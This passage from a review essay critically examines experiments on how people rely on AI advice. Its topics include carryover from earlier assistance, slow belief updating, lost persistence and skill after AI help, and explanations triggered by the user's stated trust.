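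| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed throughout | 18% (Experiment 2) | 22% (Experiment 1) |
| Mixed for about six minutes, then personalised | Nobody | 41% (Experiment 2) |

The 22% and 41% figures come from people under the same current policy but with different histories, which is the comparison needed to test for carryover. But these people were in different experiments and weren't randomly assigned between them. Participants in Experiment 1 also saw more probes, and therefore more deliberate errors, before the switch.

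Swaroop and colleagues report the 22% for all three policies, but not-overreliers should never have seen wrong advice under the mismatched policy, so it isn't clear what was counted there. The figure for the personalised policy alone is also quite uncertain, because Experiment 1 had only about 24 not-overreliers on each policy.

The two experiments also defined not-overreliers differently. In Experiment 1 they were the half of participants with the lower overreliance rate in the first ten minutes, while Experiment 2 identified them using only the two easy AI-after probes. A person who sticks to her own answers but accepts whatever she sees first could pass both probes, then follow wrong advice once the personalised policy started showing it before she had an answer. Experiment 2 may therefore have counted more people like this as not-overreliers, which would raise the 41% without anyone having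 learned a new strategy.

Comparing 18% with 41% avoids these problems because Swaroop and colleagues assigned those policies at random within one experiment. But people with the random policy differed in both their history and the advice they were seeing when the researchers measured them.

The form of advice alone could account for nearly all of that gap. Under the personalised policy, not-overreliers always saw wrong advice before answering. Under the random policy, they saw about half of it only after they had given an answer. Suppose not-overreliers follow 41% of wrong advice when it comes first, whatever their history, and never follow it when it comes second. The random group would then follow about 20% of wrong advice, and the actual figure was 18%, give or take about 4 points. Not-overreliers probably followed wrong AI-after advice occasionally, but only rarely, since Swaroop and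 colleagues had selected them for rejecting it.

In 2024, Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure overrelied on the AI more with AI-before than with AI-after. But each person had the same form of assistance all session, so this comparison also can't separate the effects of earlier and current assistance.

Without recruiting new participants, Swaroop and colleagues could compare the personalised and random groups using only the wrong advice that came before an answer. The result would be imprecise, because the random group saw less than one such recommendation per person in the last ten minutes, or around 55 in total. If the random group also followed about 40% of these recommendations, little evidence would remain for carryover within Experiment 2.

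The response times are better evidence that something carried over. In Experiment 1, not-overreliers were about 4 seconds faster per alien with the personalised policy than with AI-before, but in Experiment 2 they were about 7 seconds slower. Each experiment assigned policies at random, so a general difference between the two sets of participants would affect both policies and largely cancel out. The reversal of about 11 seconds is around two and a half times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence. However, Swaroop and colleagues started this analysis because the response times looked surprising, and a result chosen for being surprising is more likely than usual to be a fluke. The change in how they identified not-overreliers could also have affected one policy more than the other.

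These results make it plausible that early assistance affects how careful people use an AI later, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Swaroop and colleagues' claim that "they do not update how they use AI assistance later in the study" goes well beyond the data. They report average rates for the last ten minutes, which can't show whether people were gradually changing their strategy during that time.

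### The two-block test

The missing cell in the table suggests the right experiment. Participants would work through two blocks of questions, and the researchers would randomly choose the assistance for each block separately. With two policies, that makes four groups:

1. mixed, then mixed
2. mixed, then personalised
3. personalised, then mixed
4. personalised, then personalised.

The researchers measure the effect of earlier assistance by comparing people who had different assistance in the first block but the same assistance in the second. They measure the effect of current assistance by comparing people who had the same assistance in the first block but different assistance in the second.

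These made-up rates of following wrong advice in the second block show why all four groups are necessary:

| First block, then second block | If only the first policy matters | If only the current policy matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed, then mixed | 20% | 20% |
| Mixed, then personalised | 20% | 40% |
| Personalised, then mixed | 40% | 20% |
| Personalised, then personalised | 40% | 40% |

Both explanations predict the same results for groups that have the same policy in both blocks, and those are roughly the two groups that Experiment 2 compared. Only results from people who switch policies can distinguish the explanations. Both could also be partly right, or the effect of history could depend on the current policy. For example, people who learned to check might keep checking under AI-before, while people who never learned might start as soon as AI-after makes them answer first.

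Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a protocol with the same logic for AI tools that help people judge whether claims are true. One comparison varies how people practised and keeps the later test the same, while another varies whether they currently have the tool and keeps their history the same. Trattner also points out that any assessment before the end can teach people something. For example, probe questions teach a person who catches two deliberate errors that the AI makes errors. Some participants should therefore complete the two blocks without any probes beforehand. The researchers couldn't classify those people, but they could check whether the average effect of the first block was the same without the probes.

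A few other design choices would make the result easier to interpret. Everyone who gets probes should get them before the first block, so the blocks can't affect who counts as a not-overrelier. The second block should contain the same wrong recommendations, in the same form and at the same points, for everyone with the same policy. Hiding each rule until the participant clicks on it would let the researchers record what people check instead of guessing it from their answers. A longer second block would show whether any difference fades.

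Two experiments come fairly close to half of this design, because they varied what people did first and then gave everyone a similar test. In one, a financial-decision study by Wolczynski and colleagues, self-rated experts accepted more of the AI's advice on the last two decisions if the AI had withheld some of its advice earlier.

A further analysis suggests that this came from experience. Wolczynski and colleagues looked at cases where these self-rated experts had first given a wrong answer. Before the AI had withheld any advice, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates (61% and 57%). Afterwards, the rate was 67% among people whose AI sometimes withheld advice, but only 41% among those who always got it. So withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline more than it increased acceptance. However, the groups had also read different instructions. One group knew that its AI gave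 advice only when it predicted that advice would be useful, so they may have given more weight to a recommendation in the last two decisions. To avoid this problem, a two-block test would give everyone with the same second-block policy the same description of it.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a simpler kind of carryover. People who had to use an AI on earlier tasks were more likely than a control group to use it on later ones, whether the earlier tasks were easy or hard. People who had worked alone were not clearly less likely to use it than the control group. This is evidence that early experience affects whether people use an AI, but not that it affects whether they check its answers.

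The two-block test would need many participants, mainly because each sees few wrong recommendations. If history changes the rate from 22% to 41%, about 140 not-overreliers would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the true effect is 10 percentage points, which seems more realistic for an unexpected finding, the test would need about 500. Only about half of all participants are not-overreliers, so the test would require recruiting roughly 1,000 people who can pass the practice questions, about twice as many as in Experiment 2.

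## What carries over to the next task, and to work without AI

The alien experiments changed the form of assistance but kept the task and the AI the same. Outside the laboratory, people use one chatbot for many tasks, and it may be much better at some than at others. They also sometimes have to work without it. Several experiments published in 2026 examined what carries over in these situations, both in people's beliefs about the AI and in their own ability to do the work.

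### From one task to the next

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people three tasks in a row with the same simulated AI assistant. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered general-knowledge questions about pictures. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each participant did ten questions per task, for 7,200 across the study, and the order of the tasks was random. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses.

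For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, even if they had answered the question themselves, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to get the next one right. The experiment therefore measures how willing people are to hand over a question, not whether they check the AI's answer.

People who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 in a simpler one. In Biswas and colleagues' benchmark, a rational user carries nothing over, because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, because an AI that has just got nine out of ten picture questions right is probably fairly good, and a sensible user would expect somewhat more of it on the next task too.

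The figure of 3 or 4 points probably overstates how much experience carries over, because some people are more optimistic about AI in every task. Starting beliefs were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person only with herself, the link shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer significant. But 0.4 is probably too low. If a participant happens to start the second task optimistic, she will tend to finish it more optimistic too, and her starting belief in the third task will then look low by comparison.

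The random order of the tasks allows a cleaner estimate. For every 10 percentage points by which the AI had been more accurate on the previous task, people's starting belief on the next was 0.9 points higher (p < 0.001), so coming from the picture task rather than the grammar task raised it by about 5 points. The effect of a single earlier task could be larger, because half of these observations come from the third task, after everyone had used the AI on both of the others. There is clearly some carryover, but it looks fairly small.

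### Learning at half speed

A wrong starting belief does less harm if people correct it quickly. Biswas and colleagues compared the speed of correction with a Bayesian benchmark, which treats a person's starting belief as if it came from an imaginary record of *n*₀ earlier answers. If *m* is the benchmark belief just before the AI's *t*-th answer, and *f* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the belief should change by

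(*f* − *m*) / (*n*₀ + *t*).

To estimate *n*₀, the researchers asked people at the start of each task how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer was right, and if it was wrong. Suppose a participant starts at 60%, and says she would go up to 64% after a right answer and down to 54% after a wrong one. Her estimates fit a record of nine earlier AI answers, because (1 − 0.6)/10 = 0.04 and (0 − 0.6)/10 = −0.06.

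Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the benchmark (0.52 of the step). The participant in the example would go from 60% to about 62% after a right answer, although she had forecast 64%. Because the benchmark comes from people's own forecasts, the finding is partly that they changed their minds less than they had expected to.

Some of that gap is probably measurement error. Under the strictest rules, only 3,430 updates came with forecasts coherent enough to use. Looser rules kept up to 6,560 and gave rates of 0.47 to 0.49. Even coherent forecasts are rough guesses, and noise in the benchmark steps makes the estimated rate lower than the true one. But psychologists often find that people update slowly, so some of the gap is probably real.

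### How a good first task inflates reliance

Suppose two users are about to start the grammar task, where the AI is right only 30% of the time. The AI did well on the first user's previous task and badly on the second's, so the first thinks it is 80% accurate and the second thinks it is 50% accurate. If 3 points of every 10-point difference carry over, the first user's estimate of the AI's accuracy starts 9 points higher on the new task, say at 69% compared with 60%. Both users think they would get 65% of the grammar questions right alone, and both hand over a question whenever they expect the AI to do better.

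1. Only the first user hands over the first question. The AI gets it wrong.
2. With *n*₀ = 9, a Bayesian would drop from 69% to 62% and stop handing over questions. At half speed, the first user drops only to about 65.5%, so she hands over the second question too.
3. The AI gets that one wrong as well. She drops to about 63% and stops.

Because her first task went well, she hands the AI two questions, each with a 30% chance of a right answer instead of 65%. She recovers quickly because the AI is wrong most of the time and she sees every correct answer. If she didn't see the answers, she might keep handing over questions for much longer.

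Real people's choices shift more gradually with their beliefs. In the fitted model for the grammar task, a belief 9 points higher would raise a person's chance of handing over a question from 50% to about 55%.

Across all three tasks, a belief 10 points higher went with about 20% higher odds of delegating. Self-confidence worked in the other direction: at the same belief about the AI, 10 more points of confidence went with about 14% lower odds. (The paper's introduction says that confidence didn't matter once beliefs were held constant, but its results show that it did.)

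Biswas and colleagues conclude that people rely on AI primarily because of what they believe about its accuracy, but the task seems to have mattered at least as much. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were more than twice as high for planning a day trip as for judging a sentence's grammar, a difference as large as a 45-point change in belief would make. Planning a trip takes much more work, so people may have delegated to save time rather than to improve accuracy.

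### When the AI disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how people perform after losing access to AI. They recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments, two with fraction problems and one with reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, a US college entrance test. People in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, it already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 12, 11 or 5 problems, depending on the experiment, they removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The sessions took 13 to 15 minutes, so people had the AI for roughly ten minutes.

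Participants could skip any problem. Their pay didn't depend on right answers and there was no penalty for wrong ones, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. These are the results for the last three problems:

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
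| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference is statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment (p = 0.24).

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could pass that test by copying. In all, they excluded 25% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak solvers stayed in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone a short test without help first, and the gap in solving fell from 16 points to 6. Roughly pooling the skipping results from the second and third experiments gives an effect of about 0.17 standard deviations (p = 0.02), which is small but probably not zero.

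It's also possible that the AI group missed some learning rather than lost any ability. The control group had just practised on the same problems without help, and one of the three final fraction problems exactly repeated a practice problem. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that people can do worse after losing a useful tool even if the tool hasn't changed them. In the last two experiments, Liu and colleagues also took a sidebar away from the control group, but it held only worked examples or general tips, which are much easier to do without. A test the next day would show whether the gap outlasts the annoyance of losing the AI.

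Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up sooner. Getting answers in seconds may make ordinary work feel slow, and people who don't struggle with problems may never find out what they can do. The experiments didn't measure either of these.

### Answers or hints

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group reported using the AI mainly to get answers, 27% reported using it for hints or clarifications, and 12% reported not using it. The people who used it for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who used it for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group.

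People in these groups chose how to use the AI rather than being randomly assigned, and described their use only afterwards. Liu and colleagues note that the groups scored similarly on a test beforehand, but that test had only three easy problems, so it can't show much about how similar the groups were.

People who had the AI but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, which also worked alone. The AI is unlikely to have caused this difference, since these people didn't use it. More likely, the people who chose to do without it were better at fractions or more motivated. Those who asked the AI directly for answers may likewise have been worse at fractions or less interested to begin with.

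Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, did randomise how much of the solution the AI revealed. Their analysis covers 132 people who solved puzzles by working out the order of six objects from a list of clues. Participants worked alone for 8 minutes, then with or without an AI for 20 minutes, then alone again for 8 minutes. Those with the AI could ask for help once per puzzle, for a small points penalty. It always correctly revealed the position of either one object or three, depending on the group. Everyone saw the full solution after each puzzle.

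Wu and colleagues scored people by how many objects they placed correctly per minute. The three-position AI seemed to help while people had it (p < 0.10), and afterwards they did about as well as people who had never had an AI. The one-position AI brought no extra improvement while people had it, and they were slower or less accurate afterwards (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that asking for such a small piece of the answer interrupts people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. This might be true, but the evidence is weak, and people asked that AI for help on only 22% of puzzles, so it didn't interrupt them often.

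So giving away less of the answer didn't protect learning here, and may even have hurt it. Good hints could still help, because one object's position is only a fragment of the answer, whereas a teacher's hint would usually show how to find the next step.

People again chose how much to use the AI. Wu and colleagues matched 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles, with people who had performed similarly in the first 8 minutes but hadn't used an AI. In the last phase, the heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.2 objects correctly, while their matches took 78 seconds and placed 5.0. These gaps are large, but matching on early performance can't remove differences in motivation.

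Among people with the three-position AI, the half who started out weaker asked for help on 37% of puzzles, compared with 22% for the stronger half. The weaker half also spent a smaller share of their time working alone first (81%, compared with 91%). So if using the AI reduces learning, it will do so most for the people who most need the practice.

A school experiment by Bastani and colleagues in 44 mathematics classrooms, reanalysed by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, gives similar evidence. An ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 14 points out of 100, and a version designed as a tutor raised them by 36. On an exam without AI a few minutes later, students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 5 points lower. This 5-point difference was statistically significant in the original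 analysis, but not after Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues allowed for the small number of classrooms (p = 0.11). The evidence that gains from practising with AI can fail to carry over to work without it is therefore stronger than the evidence that such practice leaves people worse off.

### When people keep the AI's mistakes

People can also keep repeating an AI's errors after they stop using it. In an experiment by Vicente and colleagues, described by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 86 medical students trained on a simulated diagnostic task. Some trained with an AI that was right on most cases but always wrong on one difficult kind. All the students then worked without AI. On the difficult kind, those who had trained with the AI made errors 26% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. On new, ambiguous cases, they chose the diagnosis that the AI's error favoured 76% of the time, compared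 with 39% for the others.

These students did slightly better than the others on the remaining cases, so they had learned something useful along with the mistake. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn that the original significance tests treated each student's many answers as independent, but the gaps of 25 and 37 points are large enough that the conclusion probably still holds.

How the students performed afterwards may also depend on whether they found out which answers were correct. In a later experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, some medical students learned after every case whether their own answer and the AI's had been correct. On cases that depended on a diagnostic sign nobody had told them about, they were later right 56% of the time without AI, compared with 48% for students who had seen only the AI's advice. This may be a benefit of outcome feedback, but the correct answer to all these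 cases was "positive", so students who had merely become more inclined to answer "positive" would also have scored higher. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups (66% and 65%).

### What this could do to checking

These experiments are relevant to reliance on AI because checking its advice takes skill and effort. If assistance leaves people less skilled or less willing to make an effort, they may check later advice less often, or miss more errors when they do. The experiments support some steps of this argument much better than others.

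| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| An AI's good results on one task raise expectations of it on the next | Measured, with tasks in random order |
| People with higher expectations hand over more questions | Measured, as a correlation |
| People solve fewer problems alone after AI help than after unaided practice | Measured, with random assignment |
| People give up sooner after AI help | Measured, with random assignment; significant in two of three experiments |
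| People repeat an AI's errors after it has gone | Measured in one experiment with medical students |
| People with less skill or persistence check later advice less, or less well | Inferred |

The inference follows from the rule for when checking is worth the time. In the earlier example, where an uncaught error wastes 10 minutes and the AI is wrong on 20% of questions, a one-minute check that caught 90% of errors saved an average of 1.8 minutes. Suppose the user gets out of practice, so that a check takes her 1.5 minutes and catches only 70% of errors. It now saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4 minutes, which is less than the check takes. She would be right to stop checking even though the AI is no worse than before, but she would then get even less practice.

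The medical students' result suggests a more direct problem. A student who checks the AI by working through the case herself will notice its error only if she reaches a different answer. Judging by the students' error rates when working without AI, a student who had never trained with it would disagree with its wrong diagnosis on about 99% of the difficult cases, while one who had trained with it would disagree on only about 74%. On the remaining cases, the student would reach the same wrong diagnosis as the AI and take the agreement as confirmation.

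The effect may be smaller in practice, for two reasons. Checking is often easier than solving, as in the alien task, so someone who has become a bit worse at solving problems might still check answers almost as well as before. And a user who has become less accurate than the AI *should* follow it more often, so a rise in reliance after AI use isn't always a rise in overreliance.

A simple extension of Liu and colleagues' design would test the missing step. After the three unaided problems, the researchers would give both groups the AI again, with some wrong answers, and record how often people caught them. They could also repeat the test weeks later, since none of the fraction, reading or puzzle experiments followed people beyond a single session.

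### A direct test of prior exposure

In one completed trial, people received wrong advice after different earlier experiences. *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026), an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, describes the design by Kjetil Veen Rønning of the University of Stavanger. Participants with at least a year of leadership responsibility worked through three short management cases.

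| Case | Treatment group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. What is a warehouse worth? | First answer, then helpful AI advice | No AI |
| 2. How likely is it that a candidate who passed a test is one of the rare excellent ones? | First answer, then helpful AI advice | No AI |
| 3. Should the company finish a failing project? | First answer, then misleading AI advice | First answer, then the same misleading advice |

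In the third case, a company has spent $90 million on an AI model, and a competitor has released a better and cheaper one. Launching the company's own model would cost another $10 million and is forecast to lose money. The AI recommends launching anyway, largely because the company has already spent so much. The study mainly measures how far people move towards this recommendation after seeing it, on a scale of three ordered options. If the treatment group moves further, the two rounds of good advice have made people easier to mislead.

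This is half of the two-block test, and its random assignment and first answers avoid two of the main weaknesses in Swaroop and colleagues' evidence for carryover. But good advice in the first two cases may lead people to trust the AI more, and it might also help them spot the bad reasoning in the third case, because it explains how a seller's asking price or a candidate's glowing self-description can distort judgement. If these effects cancelled out, the groups would look alike even though the earlier advice had changed both trust and caution in the treatment group.

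Nobody receives good advice on the third case, so the trial also can't distinguish greater trust from less checking. If half of each group got good advice instead, greater trust should make the treatment group more likely to follow both good and bad advice, while less checking should mainly make them more likely to follow bad advice.

Rønning planned for at least 200 leaders but had 102, 53 of them in the treatment group. With so few, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 30% to 57% in the share of people who end up choosing the AI's option. Rønning already acknowledges, in the plan for interpreting null findings, that a null result would provide little evidence on whether earlier good advice makes people easier to mislead. By early November 2026, the AEA RCT Registry entry had no results, data or paper attached.

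## Changing the assistance as trust rises and falls

The Harvard experiments classified each person once, early in the session, and then kept to one policy. But a user's trust in an AI can change after every answer she sees. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested assistance that changes with the user's trust. Participants rated their trust in the AI after each problem. If the rating was very low or very high, the next advice came with an explanation or a short wait.

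Participants each worked through 30 problems. On each problem, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then found out whether they and the AI had been right, and rated how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task, from 0 to 10.

Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered two-option science questions from school exams, and doctors chose among four possible diagnoses for made-up patients. The AI was simulated, and its stated confidence ranged from 50% to 95%. The doctors had a well-calibrated AI, while the laypeople had either a well-calibrated or an overconfident one. Without the AI, laypeople got 67% of the questions right and doctors got 74% of the diagnoses right. On the laypeople's questions, the well-calibrated AI was right 71% of the time and the overconfident one 64%.

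### Trust after one problem and reliance on the next

Srinivasan and Thomason first ran the task without interventions, with 60 laypeople and 20 doctors. When doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their last trust rating was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The laypeople showed the same pattern. Overreliance was highest at ratings of 9 and 10, and underreliance was highest below 5.

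Srinivasan and Thomason treat very low and very high trust as a cognitive bias. But some of the resulting errors are errors only in hindsight. A doctor is right to overrule the AI when she has good reason to be more confident in her own diagnosis, even if the AI turns out to be correct.

It's also unclear how much of the pattern comes from trust changing over time. Some people probably gave low ratings throughout, and according to the paper, such people supply more of the low-trust data. If a few sceptics gave most of the low ratings, a policy that responds to low trust would mostly affect them, and asking people about their trust once at the start might work almost as well as asking thirty times.

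Other studies have found a weaker link between trust and behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a qualitative review, reports that when people say they trust an AI less, they don't consistently rely on it less.

### Explanations and pauses

In the main experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason counted a rating below 5 as low trust and one above 8 as high trust. They randomly assigned new participants to one of three conditions: no intervention, an intervention at every disagreement, or an intervention only when trust was past the threshold. Each condition had 30 laypeople with each of the two AIs, and 20 doctors.

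When participants' trust was low, they saw a supporting explanation, a few sentences in favor of the AI's answer. The language model GPT-4o had written a convincing one for every option, including the wrong ones. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. When their trust was high, they saw a counter-explanation, which still supported the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong.

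When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% across the two science groups and the doctors, compared with no intervention. Total inappropriate reliance (the underreliance rate plus the overreliance rate) fell by 9–38%, and final accuracy improved by 10–19%. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced overreliance by 10–23% and total inappropriate reliance by 19–36%, and improved accuracy by 8–20%.

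The groups differed more in how they responded to explanations at every disagreement:

| Group | Supporting explanations only when trust was low | Supporting explanations at every disagreement | Counter-explanations only when trust was high | Counter-explanations at every disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laypeople, well-calibrated AI | Less underreliance, higher accuracy | More underreliance when trust was low | Less overreliance, higher accuracy | Smaller benefit |
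| Laypeople, overconfident AI | The largest improvements | Less inappropriate reliance when trust was low, but not overall | Less overreliance, higher accuracy | Worse than no intervention when trust was high |
| Doctors, well-calibrated AI | Less underreliance, higher accuracy | Less inappropriate reliance when trust was low, but lower accuracy overall | Less overreliance, higher accuracy | Smaller benefit |

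Supporting explanations seem to have done more than lead people to accept more advice, good or bad. The largest fall in total inappropriate reliance (38%) was bigger than the largest fall in underreliance (31%), so overreliance must also have fallen in at least one group. By the same reasoning, counter-explanations must have reduced underreliance in at least one group. This suggests that some people were considering the advice more carefully.

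In another experiment with the well-calibrated AI, people got both kinds of explanation, each at its own threshold. They were more accurate on both tasks than people who got only one kind or none.

The researchers also tested waits without explanations, but only on the science questions. When trust was high, they showed the advice, asked people to consider it carefully, and made them wait 10 seconds. Accuracy improved and inappropriate reliance fell. When trust was low, they instead displayed "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before showing the advice, although the AI was not doing any extra thinking. This didn't help. The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait after the advice, and no group with low trust had that kind of wait without an explanation, so part of the explanations' benefit could come from the wait.

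### How strong the evidence is

Across all disagreements, the trust-triggered explanations usually helped, though less than at the extremes of trust. Random assignment makes this overall comparison fair. The larger effects at the extremes are harder to interpret, because an intervention can change people's trust and so change who is below 5 or above 8 later in the session. For example, if explanations raise the trust of the mildest sceptics, the people still giving low ratings will differ from those who give low ratings without explanations.

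These effects are also based on few people. Srinivasan and Thomason found similar trends when they calculated a separate rate for each person instead of pooling all the answers, but in most conditions, fewer than 10 people had enough disagreements at low or high trust to be included.

A better design would randomize whether the next disagreement came with an explanation each time a user's trust rating passed a threshold. Among people at the same level of trust, those who got an explanation would then differ from those who didn't only by chance, and each person's responses with and without explanations could also be compared.

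A later version of the paper adds a test with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, on the science questions. The model worked through each question ten times, and the system took the most common answer as its advice. One of the chains of reasoning behind that answer served as the supporting explanation. A chain that reached the other answer, if there was one, served as the counter-explanation. The 30 people in each condition gave these results:

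| Trust before the problem | Measure | No intervention | Trust-triggered explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Underreliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Overreliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high | Final accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is encouraging, because nobody wrote these explanations to persuade. But the counter-explanations could appear only when the model's ten attempts disagreed, so seeing one was also a sign that the model was unsure. Some of the fall in overreliance may come from this rather than from the timing, and the study had no comparison group that saw explanations at every disagreement.

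The results probably depend on the simulated AI and its users both being right about 70% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, laypeople disagree with the well-calibrated AI on about 13 of the 30 questions, and the AI is right in about 55% of those cases. An AI that was right 97% of the time would be right in about 94% of its disagreements with the same people, so a counter-explanation would nearly always cast doubt on a correct answer. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that high trust may not be a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user, and suggest comparing trust with the AI's record.

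### What the user has already seen

The condition with an explanation at every disagreement gives some evidence of carryover from earlier explanations. With the well-calibrated AI, people in this condition and people who got explanations only when their trust was low both saw a supporting explanation if they disagreed with the AI at low trust, such as a rating of 3. Compared with people who never saw explanations, these low-trust explanations reduced underreliance in the group that saw them only at low trust, but increased it in the group that saw them at every disagreement.

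Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see explanations all the time read many misleading ones and stop believing them. That seems plausible, since at the disagreement rate above, someone in that group would see about 13 explanations, around six of them supporting a wrong answer. They also suggest that people look less closely at counter-explanations that always appear. The comparison is weaker evidence than a two-block test would provide, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of people by the time their trust was low. It is still consistent with the Harvard group's claim that the effect of assistance depends on what came before it.

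None of these experiments continued after the interventions stopped, so they can't show whether people learned to use advice better. People might learn from the explanations to look for reasons for and against an answer, or they might depend on the explanations for those reasons and go back to their old habits without them. Turning the explanations off for the last ten problems would be a simple way to find out.

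Experience with AI outside the study seems to have made little difference. On the science questions with the well-calibrated AI, overreliance was between 27% and 30% no matter how often people normally used AI.

### Two users who both answer 9

The policy uses the user's most recent rating of her trust. Unlike the Harvard policy, it doesn't require information about when the AI is wrong, which makes it easier to use with a real system. But a rating doesn't show how the user reached her decisions.

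Suppose two users of the well-calibrated AI both rate their trust at 9. One likes the AI and switches to its answer in every disagreement. The other checks its answers and has found it useful, partly because she catches most of its mistakes. The AI is right in 55 of 100 disagreements.

- The user who always switches gets 55 right. Suppose counter-explanations lead her to reject 40% of the wrong advice, along with 15% of the right advice. She now gets about 65 right.
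- The user who checks accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects 90% of the wrong advice, so she gets 90 right. Counter-explanations tell her little that she hasn't already considered, but suppose they make her doubt a few good answers, so that she accepts only 85% of the right advice. She now gets about 87 right, and takes longer.

These response rates are made up, but whatever the true rates are, the policy can't treat the two users differently. Low ratings have the same problem. A user who rates the AI at 3 and ignores its advice might start reading it if the AI explained it. Another user might also rate the AI at 3 and therefore examine every answer closely. A convincing explanation would help her less, and it would support the wrong answer in nearly half of the disagreements. Someone who rates the AI at 6 but always accepts its answers would get no intervention.

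The experimental system already had the information to tell these users apart. It had the correct answer after each problem, so it could have tracked how often each person accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. But this record builds up slowly. At the same disagreement rate, wrong advice contradicts a user's own answer in only about two of her first ten problems, whereas she can give a trust rating after the first. A sensible system might start with the ratings and give more weight to behaviour as the record grows.

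### The cost of asking, and estimating trust instead

Asking for a rating didn't seem to change how people used the AI. On the science questions, Srinivasan and Thomason compared people who gave ratings with people who didn't:

| Measure | With ratings | Without ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 61.9% | 60.2% |
| Switching to the AI's answer | 48.6% | 49.9% |
| Underreliance | 40.7% | 42.0% |
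| Overreliance | 34.8% | 37.2% |

The ratings take time. The science sessions had a median length of 15 minutes, or about 30 seconds per problem, so a 3-second rating would use up a tenth of the session. The waits can take longer. Participants earned about $12 an hour, so a 15-second wait used up to 5 cents' worth of their time, while an extra 10 percentage points of accuracy on a question with a 10-cent bonus was worth 1 cent. For a serious diagnosis, the same gain in accuracy would easily justify the wait. In daily use, people might also skip the rating, or discover that an 8 gets them answers faster than a 9.

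A system that could estimate trust wouldn't have to ask. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five estimators, choosing their settings on 45 sessions and testing them on another 30. One of them, with *a* = 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, updates a running score after each problem:

new score = *r* × (2*a* − 1) + (1 − *r*) × old score

The score starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1. If *r* is 0.2, two right answers raise the score to 0.2 and then 0.36, and a wrong answer then lowers it to about 0.09.

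This score had a correlation of 0.43 with people's actual ratings. The best estimator, a linear model of how trust changes after each problem, reached 0.51. All five estimators were poor at finding the moments when the policy should act. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of low-trust (or high-trust) moments an estimator finds with the share of the moments it flags that are correct. An estimator that found half of the low-trust moments and was wrong about half of those it flagged would score 0.5.

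The four simplest estimators all used the AI's record. One also used the AI's confidence, and another also used the accuracy of the user's first answers. None of them used whether the user had taken the advice, though that seems an obvious clue, since trust and switching were closely linked. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that the user's confidence, expertise and past experience with AI might also help.

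Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, avoid the problem by treating reliance itself as trust, without trying to find out what the user believes. Their system uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which choice is best in which circumstances. Before each decision, it estimates the best answer from the details of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI. It then marks any opinion that matches this estimate as one to trust. Using data from three earlier studies, Henrique and Santos calculated that following these marks would have raised the rewards people earned by 10–38%. No users saw the marks, so people might have ignored them or followed them without thinking.

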